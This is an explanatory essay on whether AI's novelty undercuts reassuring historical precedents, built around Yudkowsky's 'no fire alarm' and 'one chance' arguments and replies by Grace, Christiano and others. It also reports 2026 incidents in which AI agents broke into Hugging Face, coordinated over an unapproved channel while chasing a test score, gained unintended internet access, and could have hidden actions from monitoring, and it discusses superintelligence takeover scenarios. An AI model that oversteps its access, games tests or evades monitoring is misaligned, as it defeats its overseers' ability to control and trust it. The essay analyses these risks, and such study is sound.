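# How arguments from AI's novelty are used to set aside reassuring historical precedents

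## What a reassuring precedent claims and how novelty can defeat it

People who debate whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe rely heavily on comparisons with older technologies. Nuclear weapons have existed for eighty years without ending civilisation, and air travel, once risky, became routine. People who doubt that AI will end in disaster cite cases like these as reasons to expect a similar outcome for AI. People who fear disaster often answer that AI is too different for the old cases to count as evidence.

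*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), whose compilers mostly do not share the skepticism, describes a group of skeptical arguments that use the past to predict the future. They claim that patterns of innovation will repeat with AI and that approaches that worked elsewhere will work again. The reply that AI is new is hard to assess, because a new technology differs from every old one in thousands of ways and a critic can always find a difference. The question is which differences weaken the precedent.

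*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. This is separate from making the system capable, since a very capable system could pursue the wrong aims very effectively. *Superintelligence* means an AI system much more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. The usual definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain (quoted in Rafizadeh, *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*). Some writers use a stricter definition, a system smarter than all of humanity combined, which matters if the question is whether it could win a fight against humanity.

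The word "superintelligence" has also picked up a looser use. In September 2026, President Trump proposed at the United Nations that people call frontier AI "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*). When Meta's chief AI officer warned later that year that superintelligence was arriving, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* explained that he did not mean Trump's new name for AI. The people in this debate don't use the word in Trump's sense either.

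### Who is arguing

The most confident pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit, and Nate Soares, its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Yudkowsky once gave a newspaper columnist a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a fair but unconvinced review, sets out the steps of the book's argument. Engineers build a modern AI model by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can read those numbers and work out what the model will do. Training for success also tends to produce systems that behave as if they wanted things, and the builders cannot reliably choose which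 things. A superintelligence with strange aims would have little use for people, and people would lose a conflict with it.

*Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, a page in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, answers its title question with "Yes." It lists ten ways in which nuclear weapons are easier to manage than superintelligence and concludes that analogies exist but "only apply in narrow ways."

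A second group takes the danger seriously but still rejects some of these dismissals. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano grants that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. But he denies that people can learn nothing about alignment before the first critical try, meaning the first time humanity depends on a system that could cause irrecoverable disaster if misaligned. (Commenters on Yudkowsky's 2026 post *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* object that he never said "nothing" and that his question is whether people will learn enough.) The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly argues in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) that people still learn from failures that do not kill everyone. The philosopher William MacAskill has put the chance of an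 existential catastrophe from AI at roughly 1 to 10 percent, depending on what one counts. He calls the risk of an AI takeover enormously important, but he objects to the book's near-certainty and its reliance on a global halt.

Others treat AI as an ordinary technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" broadly, to include electricity and the internet, and they object that both utopians and doomsayers treat AI as something like a separate species. Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they added that normal does not mean mundane or predictable. A reviewer at Jotwell, where legal scholars write about work they admire, reads their position as implying that society can control AI through its normal processes,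 without treating it as unprecedented.

Opponents of the reassuring precedent think AI will break the pattern set by electricity and the internet. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes them as expecting that AI systems will soon automate the work of building better AI, that superintelligence will follow quickly, and that the world will then change in years where earlier technologies took decades. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning as well as their forecast. It argues that they jump from "impacts arrive gradually" to "this is continuous with past technologies", though it allows that impacts may well be gradual at first. The two sides mostly agree about what happened in the past but disagree about what AI is, and therefore about which parts of the past apply to it.

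### The form of the argument

A *reassuring precedent* is a past danger that people managed well enough and that someone now cites as a reason to expect the same of advanced AI. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. A past technology was dangerous.
2. Some mechanism made it manageable.
3. AI resembles that technology.
4. So AI will probably be manageable too.

In conversation, people tend to name the danger and the good outcome without explaining what produced that outcome. But that explanation, the precedent's *mechanism*, determines which similarities between the past case and AI matter to the argument. Nuclear peace may offer a good deal of reassurance about AI if it came from something people could build again, but none if it came from luck.

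Before 2000, programmers discovered that much of the world's software stored years as two digits and might fail when 1999 ended. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* recalls how talk of a computer-induced apocalypse made a repairable engineering problem look beyond human control, and warns that dramatic stories about AI can do the same. According to the column, the date problem took a great deal of repair, testing and coordination, but it had identifiable causes and practical responses.

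The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that in such a comparison, the case one reasons from is the *source* and the case one reasons about is the *target*. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities between them the *positive analogy* and the known differences the *negative analogy*. The philosopher Mary Hesse later put source and target side by side in two columns. For the year-2000 problem, the columns would look something like this.

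| | Year-2000 fault | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | A danger in software on which society relies | Much the same |
| Negative analogy | Programmers could find the cause by reading the code | Nobody can find the cause by reading a model's numbers |
| Negative analogy | Everyone knew the date of the danger | Nobody knows the date, or whether there is one |
| Outcome | People fixed it in time | To be inferred |

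Hesse drew the columns to show that an argument from analogy depends on two sorts of relation. Reading across shows where the cases resemble each other, and reading down shows what caused what within a single case. People arguing about whether AI is "like" some older technology usually only read across, so they miss the mechanism.

### Which differences matter

Some differences between a precedent and a new case have no bearing on the conclusion. David Hume thought that every departure from similarity weakens an analogy in proportion, which would let a critic defeat any precedent by listing enough differences. Similarities can be irrelevant too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from Peter Achinstein, in which "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. That similarity gives no reason to infer that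 congruent line segments are found in groups, as swans are.

English law offers a clearer illustration. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill because of a dead snail in her ginger beer. The manufacturer owed her reasonable care because its carelessness could foreseeably hurt her and because she had no chance to examine the drink first. A court later extended the principle to a firm whose negligent repairs caused a lift to collapse. The obvious differences between a lift and a bottle of ginger beer did not matter, because passengers cannot inspect the lift either. But the principle did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. Although a crane looks much more like a lift than a bottle does, the workman's case lacked a feature on which the original ruling depended.

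Hesse tried to capture this in a rule that an analogy becomes unacceptable once the known differences include the essential properties or causal relations of the source. In her example, physicists had successfully modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid, but heat turned out not to be conserved as a fluid is. Since conservation is central to how fluids flow, Hesse thought the analogy should be abandoned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "essential" has no fixed meaning. A rectangle and a box differ deeply, yet the fact that a square encloses the most area of any rectangle with the same perimeter is still a good reason to guess that a cube encloses the most volume of any box with the same surface area.

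Paul Bartha's account (2010) deals with this by starting from the source case alone. The person making the argument must first explain how the shared features are connected to the outcome in the source, a connection Bartha calls the *prior association*. For the rectangle, it is a particular proof, and the features that matter are the ones the proof uses. The person then asks whether any of those features is known to be missing in the target. If one is, the analogy has a *critical disanalogy*. Other differences don't count against the analogy.

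Some differences from a precedent strengthen the argument based on it. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Ancient Mars was probably warmer than Mars is now, and so less like Antarctica, but the warmth makes it a better candidate for life than present-day Mars. AI may also differ from its precedents in ways that help. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that people who really understood the AI they were building could choose a great deal about how it thinks, whereas nobody can choose the physics of a nuclear reactor. They add that nobody is near that understanding.

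Less pessimistic people also point out differences between AI and older cases. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, records a speaker who rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons because it encourages fatalism. Christiano objects to an analogy pessimists often draw between training an AI and natural selection, which produced humans who do not much care about spreading their genes. He says engineers can deliberately shape training, so animal breeding is the better comparison, and breeding for friendliness would plausibly work up to a level far beyond current human abilities. The book itself compares alignment with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, and it would have to drop those comparisons if novelty ruled out all reasoning from old cases.

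### When a dismissal is earned

A *disanalogy*, in what follows, is a difference between the past case and AI that someone offers as a reason not to carry the lesson over. A *dismissal* is the rejection of the precedent on that ground, and it is *earned* when all of the following hold:

- The difference is real. AI has the feature in question, or will have it by the time it matters, and the past case did not.
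- The difference disables the mechanism. What made the past case turn out well would not work, or would not work well enough, for AI.
- Nothing else does the same work for AI.

This test is original to this reference. Its first two requirements follow Bartha fairly closely. The last goes further because a safety precedent matters for its outcome, which people can also reach by another route. The test applies here to the hope that a visible warning will rouse people in time, to trial and error, to humanity's survival of nuclear weapons, to arms control, to the safety records of aviation and medicines, to the law's ability to catch up with technology, and to market pressure and liability.

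The hardest requirement to meet is that nothing else serves as a substitute, because it covers every possible substitute, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Christiano makes a related complaint about Yudkowsky's treatment of alignment research, that objections to one way of carrying out an idea do not show that the idea will fail, since future researchers get to choose the details. Still, a critic cannot reasonably be expected to refute every imaginable substitute. It seems fair to ask the person offering reassurance to name one, and to ask the critic to address the best one anyone has named.

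Programmers fixed the year-2000 problem by finding the faulty code and changing it, but a trained model has no equivalent line of code to find. This difference in readability seems real, and it matters because the repair depended on reading the code. Kraus notes some substitutes: developers can pause training, try clever test cases and make changes, and they can set cheap AI models to watch a more powerful one for signs of malice. Yudkowsky and Soares argue, however, that with a superintelligence the adversary may be the system itself, so passing the tests would prove little. The year-2000 precedent therefore offers rather weak comfort about superintelligence, and whether it offers any depends on how far people can trust tests on a system that might be trying to pass them. It offers considerably stronger comfort about present-day software that merely contains AI.

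Even when it is justified, dismissing a reassuring precedent only removes a reason to expect things to go well, without giving a reason to expect them to go badly. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident that AI will turn out manageable, partly because of nuclear history. If the nuclear comparison fails, her confidence should fall to whatever her other evidence supports, which might be 85 percent or 40 percent. The failure alone doesn't justify a drop to 5 percent. Kraus makes much the same point about the list of ten differences from nuclear weapons, calling it "simply another analogy". He adds a difference that suggests AI may be less dangerous, which is that nuclear weapons descend from lethal explosives, while superintelligence, so far, descends from fairly harmless chat assistants.

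A failed comparison can also be useful. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and found that many uses of the comparison do not need the two technologies to be alike. If policymakers know which difference between the technologies would probably keep a successful nuclear policy from working for AI, they know what a replacement would have to do.

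## "No fire alarm": whether a visible warning will come and be acted on

The most general reassurance about AI is that people react to a danger once they can see it, even if they ignored it while it was abstract. On this view, if AI becomes dangerous, there will be signs, and companies and governments will act on them. That holds only if a sign appears while there is still time to respond and enough people act on it together.

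Yudkowsky argued against both parts of this hope in a 2017 essay about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at more or less all intellectual work. Many researchers then thought AGI was decades away, and some concluded that work on alignment could wait until it was closer. Yudkowsky thought no event would ever publicly settle whether AGI was close, so people waiting for one would wait until it was too late.

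### What an alarm does that smoke does not

His argument starts from a psychology experiment. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who sat alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. When the other two people in the room were actors told to show no concern, only 10 percent did. When all three people were real participants, someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups. According to a psychology textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, the other groups kept quiet even after smoke had filled the room.

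If three people each had a 75 percent chance of reporting the smoke and acted independently, at least one of them would report it about 98 percent of the time (1 − 0.25³). In the experiment, someone reported it in 38 percent of the groups, which is a large shortfall even though there were only eight groups.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky. Each person hides their worry, sees that the others look calm, and concludes that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*.

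A fire alarm gets people to leave, he says, although it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is. He could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. But everyone hears an alarm and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. In his sense, a *fire alarm* is a signal that makes it socially acceptable for everyone to act at once. He expected AI to produce plenty of smoke, in the form of impressive or worrying results that people could argue about, but he denied that it would ever produce an alarm.

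### Experts who did not see it coming

Yudkowsky used historical examples to explain why warning signs about AI would stay open to dispute. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading projects knew even less. Some respected thinkers still called heavier-than-air flight impossible four years after the Wrights flew, and most of the world learned that atomic weapons existed from the headlines about Hiroshima.

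Yudkowsky thinks this happens because the people at the very front of a field determine when a breakthrough arrives, so the average expert's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to the timing. Experts also judge difficulty by the tools they have now, while the breakthrough will come with better ones. When he asked around, the most common guess was that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

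He also had more recent evidence. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One said that programs would not reach 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, a test that requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best recent result was between 50 and 60 percent, and within months a new paper reported about 70 percent.

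A survey of 352 researchers gave him another example. Some of them estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 44 years. Others estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which is nearly the same thing, and their combined forecast put the same chance at 121 years. The questionnaire may explain part of the gap, since the second group had first estimated dates for individual occupations and may have felt that "all of them" had to come later.

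Milestones don't settle the argument either. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned at least as much about chess as about AI, because chess turned out to need less general intelligence than some had supposed. Yudkowsky considered AlphaGo, the program that beat top players at the board game Go, a better sign of general progress, but he admitted that anyone could argue the opposite. He predicted that even shortly before AGI, the heads of major research groups would be publishing articles that called it foolish to worry about extinction. He also doubted that a shock would make failing institutions competent. He wrote that a country that protects its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords will not change after the next leak of a hundred million of them.

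Very little of this argument depends on AI being new. Yudkowsky's main cases are aeroplanes and nuclear physics, and he presents AI as a harder instance of an old pattern. People cite "no fire alarm" as a reason why history cannot reassure us, but the essay itself argues from history and is open to the same questions as any other precedent. Wright and Fermi are only two cases, and Yudkowsky chose them because the experts were surprised. He does not count the inventions that experts expected soon but took much longer, though he concedes that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right. I take the cases as good evidence that an expert's confident "not yet" is worth little.

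They are much weaker evidence about how people respond to a danger that has already shown itself. After Hiroshima nobody doubted that atomic bombs existed. A *warning shot* is a harmful but survivable event that reveals a larger danger. It gives people evidence, whereas an alarm in Yudkowsky's sense makes it acceptable to act on evidence they may already have. A school fire drill gets everyone outside although nothing is burning. A cook who puts out a small kitchen fire and never mentions it has had a warning shot that alarmed nobody else. Someone who hopes that an AI accident will rouse the world needs it both to reveal the danger and to make acting on it acceptable.

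### Whether people need an alarm

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, had led the survey that Yudkowsky cited. She agreed with about half of his essay but thought he was wrong about how alarms work. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm was also ringing, and people who were with actors still stayed in the room. In 1979, a fire at a Woolworths store killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where diners had apparently been unwilling to leave before they finished or paid. Grace is not sure how well supported that explanation is. When people do leave, she suspects the reasons are mostly mundane: the alarm wakes them, the noise is unbearable, or the university police will make a fuss if they stay.

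She is also unsure how much of the original result comes from embarrassment. Participants who had done nothing told Latané and Darley that they had decided the smoke was not from a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suspected a "truth gas" that would make them answer the questionnaire honestly. In an earlier experiment, people reacted less to an emergency when others could also see it, even if those others could not see their reaction. Being with others may therefore change what people believe about the smoke, as well as what they dare to do about it. If so, a warning would have to change people's minds and not only give them permission to act.

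Grace says that in ordinary life, concern builds by steps. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person sniffs and agrees, and a third gets up to look. She thinks societies do much the same, and in two cases they acted without everybody seeing the danger at once. A few researchers worried early about CFCs, which were thinning the ozone layer. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported that the evidence strongly supported their concerns, and several countries then banned some uses. When biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, a few raised concerns, and others resisted until the Asilomar conference of 1975, where the field agreed on precautions.

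If she is right, the ozone layer had no fire alarm either, and people still protected it. Yudkowsky's dismissal would then fail the first requirement of the test for an earned dismissal, that the difference between AI and the precedent be real.

One commenter on Grace's reply, *Beyond fire alarms*, accepted that most risks come without an alarm but thought this was bad news, because somebody has to pay to set up a way of creating common knowledge and for most risks nobody does. Grace says that the gradual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI. Her successful cases were also slow. Eleven years passed between the Academy's report and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries agreed to cut CFCs. That was quick enough for a danger that built up over decades, but a response that slow might be useless against one that builds up in two years. So if a difference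 between AI and these cases weakens the reassurance, it is more likely to be speed than the missing alarm.

Grace's most practical point is that people build fire alarms. A laboratory discovery won't serve as an alarm on its own, so somebody has to decide in advance what will trigger the alarm and what people must do when it goes off. People who write such a rule long before any emergency have little reason to worry about looking frightened, so she expects them to be more cautious than people on the spot.

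### Alarms that turned out false

Past false alarms give skeptics another reason to expect people to dismiss a warning about AI, and to think they would be right to. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from CSIS, a Washington policy institute, treats AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. In 1964 the *New Republic* declared an age of famine, but obesity became the problem instead. In the early 1970s some writers thought the planet could not sustain four billion people, and it now holds eight billion. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) cites Yudkowsky's own earlier claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that the number of these expected disasters, and the similar ways in which the ideas spread, suggest a common social pattern, whatever the merits of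 any single forecast.

This objection also relies on precedent, so it needs the same scrutiny as the reassuring precedents. Some of the old scares concerned much smaller dangers. Victorian doctors speculated that "railway madness" made train passengers violent, and by-laws confined "insane persons" to separate carriages. The doctors were wrong about a local hazard, which is poor evidence that claims of a global one are wrong too.

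Other alarms may look false because people heeded them. Programmers repaired the year-2000 fault before it could do much damage, so a quiet New Year does not show that the danger was imaginary. In *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, Noonan passes on an acquaintance's theory that because 2000 turned out all right, people assumed later technology would too, and did little to prevent the harms of social media algorithms. If that is right, a successful response to one alarm makes the next one harder to believe.

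Nobody seems to know how often such alarms are false. The forum post *Please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech* describes asking several people in AI safety for a list of past predictions of technological doom, which none of them had. The proposed list would also record whether several people working on the technology believed it was dangerous, which matters for AI because many of its builders are worried. The Guardian's reviewer cites a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median probability for outcomes as bad as human extinction was 5 percent. Among those who had thought a lot about the question it was 9 percent, although people who are already worried may think about it more. The reviewer says of Yudkowsky that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

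The record of false alarms justifies assigning a low starting probability to a scare with no particular evidence behind it. That record matters much less once there are events people can examine, and several such events happened in 2026.

### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI *agents*, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI then began a broad review of what its models had been doing. In September one of its research models also gained limited internet access that the company had not intended. By late October OpenAI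 had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The July attack fits the definition of a warning shot. It did harm, people survived it, and it showed that hundreds of agents could cooperate through a channel that nobody had approved. Its wider meaning is open to dispute, much as Yudkowsky had said warning signs would be. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored, and that stealing the answers mattered less. A skeptic can take comfort from this, because a program that overreaches for a test score is a long way from one that seeks power. A pessimist can reply that the agents crossed a security boundary even for something so petty.

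OpenAI did change its conduct after the September incident. It paused training of its most capable models, barred internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of the environments holding them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and the company fixed them and resumed training on October 1. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to September 20, so the pause lasted eleven days at most.

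Outside checks on the repairs are incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on October 22 that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, so part of the best-documented change in conduct still rests on the company's word.

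Many of the other reactions were statements. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, describes many AI company figures and experts warning that development is moving too hastily and that people could lose control of it. One of them was Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, whose September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to coordinate its speed. Yudkowsky's forecast looks partly wrong here. He expected the heads of leading laboratories to keep dismissing the fear of extinction until the end, but at least some of them now help to spread it. Concern about the risk has become respectable without any single event causing the change, roughly as Grace's account would predict.

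Governments also acted, though with less agreement about the danger. On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, and the White House unveiled an executive order alongside it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, while Trump called it morally binding. The vice president said that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). According to iDNES.cz, Trump does not share the fears of people who warn of catastrophe, and he says that nobody can put the brakes on AI. The Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" it.

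A few days later, after meeting the companies' leaders, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal government's efforts to keep America's lead in the technology, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). This is a considerable reaction to AI, but it is hard to call it a reaction to the July attack. People may all see the same warning and still disagree about how to respond.

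The accord began as a statement but now includes deadlines. On December 3 officials met representatives of the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX), and the White House set out what they had agreed, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, 2026, the companies are to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor the safety of their models. They are also to announce by then a process for controls that, among other things, keep models from getting into digital systems "in unexpected ways". They committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

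The phrase about unexpected access fits the July attack rather well, which suggests that the incidents shaped the commitments. The first deadline falls more than five months after the attack. Regulators would normally consider that fast, but OpenAI's models got past their limits again in only ten weeks, from July to September. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet the deadlines, and if they do, the accord will have changed conduct. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that misses a deadline risks mainly its reputation.

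Grace advised writing the rule before the emergency, and the December commitments partly do that by setting out who will monitor the models and by when. But none of those the White House announced specifies a finding that would require a company to stop training, so an auditor who discovered something alarming would still have to persuade others to act.

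## "One chance": the case against relying on trial and error

Even if nobody heeds a warning, people can learn from the accident that follows. Early steam boilers burst and killed the people working beside them, so engineers studied the wreckage, fitted better safety valves and began inspecting boilers regularly. Aircraft and nuclear reactors became safer in a similar way. People who take comfort from this expect developers to make AI safe by correcting what goes wrong, so they don't have to claim that it is safe now.

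Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a well-known version of the argument in a post on X in May 2024. He suggested that nobody in 1925 could have worked out how to make long-haul passenger jets safe, because the turbojet had not yet been invented. He credited the great safety of today's transoceanic flights to "decades of careful engineering and iterative refinements". He expected AI to follow the same course, with developers improving its safety as they made it smarter.

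Trial and error works because, after a failure, people can still examine what went wrong, change the design and build again. Suppose a new design has an even chance of working. An engineer who can try ten times has a 99.9 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.5¹⁰), and in practice does better by learning from each failure. An engineer who can try only once has a 50 percent chance. Losing the extra tries matters much less when failure is unlikely. If the design has only one chance in a thousand of failing, a single try has about the same chance of success as the first engineer's ten.

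### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's answer is that one kind of AI failure would leave nobody to build the next version. *AGI Ruin*, a long list of dangers he posted in 2022, argues that an AI below a certain level of ability can go wrong without killing everyone, so people can study it freely. It argues that an unaligned AI above that level would kill everyone, so people have to get alignment right the first time they run one. This is the first critical try, and he thinks nearly all of the danger comes from it.

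Yudkowsky doesn't think alignment is impossible. If people received a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he says, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of what the textbook would contain comes from neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. For decades researchers built them with a complicated function called a sigmoid, which made networks with many layers hard to train. A much simpler function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, worked far better. Researchers could take decades over this because a bad network did no harm. He expects the first attempt to align a dangerous AI to rely on the equivalent of sigmoids.

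He also thinks time is limited, because even if the leading company holds back, several weaker competitors will be able to build a dangerous AI about two years later. In his view, a time limit with unlimited safe tries would be a grave threat by historical standards, as would a single try with unlimited time, and humanity has both a time limit and only one try.

Many people replied that developers could practise on weaker systems. Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 4 May 2026 with *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, in which he uses three historical failures to explain what he means by having one chance. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

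### Three historical failures

NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to wear out. Nobody could go and fix it, so its designers had made it able to receive new software by radio. On 11 November 1982, engineers sent an update meant to keep the battery from draining too far. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction to undo the mistake, and NASA never regained contact.

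Yudkowsky calls this difficulty inaccessibility. The radio link was a good workaround for the distance to Mars, but the distance mattered again as soon as the link broke. He compares the link to the wings of an aeroplane, which hold the plane up without making it weightless. For AI, the equivalent of the radio link is whatever lets developers monitor, retrain or shut down a model. If a fault damages those controls, developers can't use them to repair it. The monitoring weakness that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI was in this sort of control.

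A commenter on the essay objected that the Viking engineers made their mistake on Earth, where more careful work could have prevented it. That seems right, although another commenter pointed out that the engineers were short of time because that type of battery is ruined if it drains completely. The case is good evidence that a mistake in the repair channel does far more damage than the same mistake anywhere else, but poor evidence that remote repairs usually fail.

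The second failure is the Mars Observer, which NASA launched in September 1992 at a cost of $813 million. NASA lost contact eleven months later, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapour, which collected in the pipes during the long flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had earlier probes to learn from, vacuum chambers for testing equipment, and almost exact knowledge of the relevant physics. But no test on the ground had reproduced eleven months of weightlessness in a vacuum.

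The difficulty is that NASA had never flown this probe, however much it had learned from others. Yudkowsky says repeatedly that the earlier experience helped and that the mission would have failed sooner without it, but it was still not enough. He thinks AI developers are in a much worse position because they understand what happens inside their models far less well than NASA understood space.

His third example is the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that France began building in 1929 to prevent a sudden German victory. French planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they thought an army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to cross it, which would give French troops time to arrive. In May 1940 the Germans crossed faster than that, and France fell. Yudkowsky's point is that France could not go back to 1929 and extend the line.

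He calls this difficulty "ruin", after gambler's ruin in mathematics. A gambler who bets everything and loses may learn a lot, but he has no money left to bet again.

One commenter, drawing on the military historian Bret Devereaux, wrote that France built the Maginot Line to push any German attack north through the Low Countries, where the French field army could meet it in one large battle. The line did push the attack north, but France lost the battle and misjudged how much Germany wanted from the war. This account makes the forts look better, but it hardly weakens Yudkowsky's point about ruin, because France still had one chance and lost it. Yudkowsky also notes that the French command had ignored war games suggesting that Germany could come through the Ardennes.

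Of these difficulties, only novelty depends on how unfamiliar a thing is. The others also arise with familiar things. Viking 1's engineers had been operating it for six years but couldn't reach it, and France had fought Germany a generation earlier. So most of Yudkowsky's case would still hold if AI were a familiar technology, provided that one failure could kill everyone. Defending LeCun's comparison by listing the ways AI resembles earlier machines answers only the point about novelty. To answer the point about ruin, a defender would have to show that an AI failure is very unlikely to kill everyone, or that people can keep it from doing so.

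None of the three failures was a disaster on the scale Yudkowsky fears. NASA later landed other craft on Mars, and France was free again after about four years because its allies had not fallen. Yudkowsky accepts that losing the Mars Observer was no disaster for humanity. Although each probe gets only one chance, its builders can try again with another, so spaceflight as a whole is a good example of trial and error.

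A former aerospace engineer, commenting on *Irretrievability*, gave cubesats (very small satellites built from standard parts) as an example of engineers improving through repeated attempts. Until about 2009, roughly half of them either never made contact after launch or fell silent within days. The failure rate later dropped to about a fifth. He thinks much of the improvement came from companies that launched many copies of one design and from builders who bought parts that had already flown, which in effect gave them extra tries. If an AI killed everyone, no engineers would be left to learn from the failure and try again.

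### Small failures inside a large one

Yudkowsky has an imaginary French general of 1929 make the usual objections to the phrase "one chance". The general says there will be many clashes between soldiers, and France won't be defeated because one French soldier is killed. Yudkowsky replies that a project can allow only one attempt overall even if most of its parts can be retried. Someone starting a shoe company can redesign the shoe many times, but usually gets one try at the company before the money runs out.

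The general also says that the Germans will arrive one battalion at a time, so France can learn from the first. They did arrive that way, but France could not rebuild the Maginot Line before the next battalion came.

The important factor was how long the *correction cycle*, the time from noticing a failure to having a working remedy in place, took compared with how fast the trouble grew. A commenter asked whether AI might be more forgiving, since trouble could develop slowly enough for a worldwide ban on training new models to take effect partway through. The answer depends on how quickly AI systems gain ability and how quickly governments can act, and the Maginot Line isn't evidence about either.

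### When a try is critical

In an essay on first critical tries published two years before Yudkowsky's, Carlsmith noted that almost any action can be a critical try. The danger of one depends on how likely it is to fail. If Carlsmith drinks from a bottle of water that contains a deadly poison, he will never learn from the mistake, but he doesn't worry because poison is so unlikely. Similarly, if a small science experiment near a supervolcano somehow set off an eruption that killed everyone, nobody could try again, but people with good evidence that it won't can reasonably go ahead.

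One commenter on *Irretrievability* argued that extinction is always irreversible, so calling AI a "one-shot" extinction risk adds nothing to calling it an extinction risk. Others replied that some extinction risks allow more than one attempt at prevention. With enough warning of an asteroid heading for Earth, people could launch a mission to deflect it and, if it failed, learn why and launch another before impact. A critical try, however, is an act that itself tends to prevent further tries. Launching a hostile superintelligence is a critical try because the superintelligence could stop people from building a better one.

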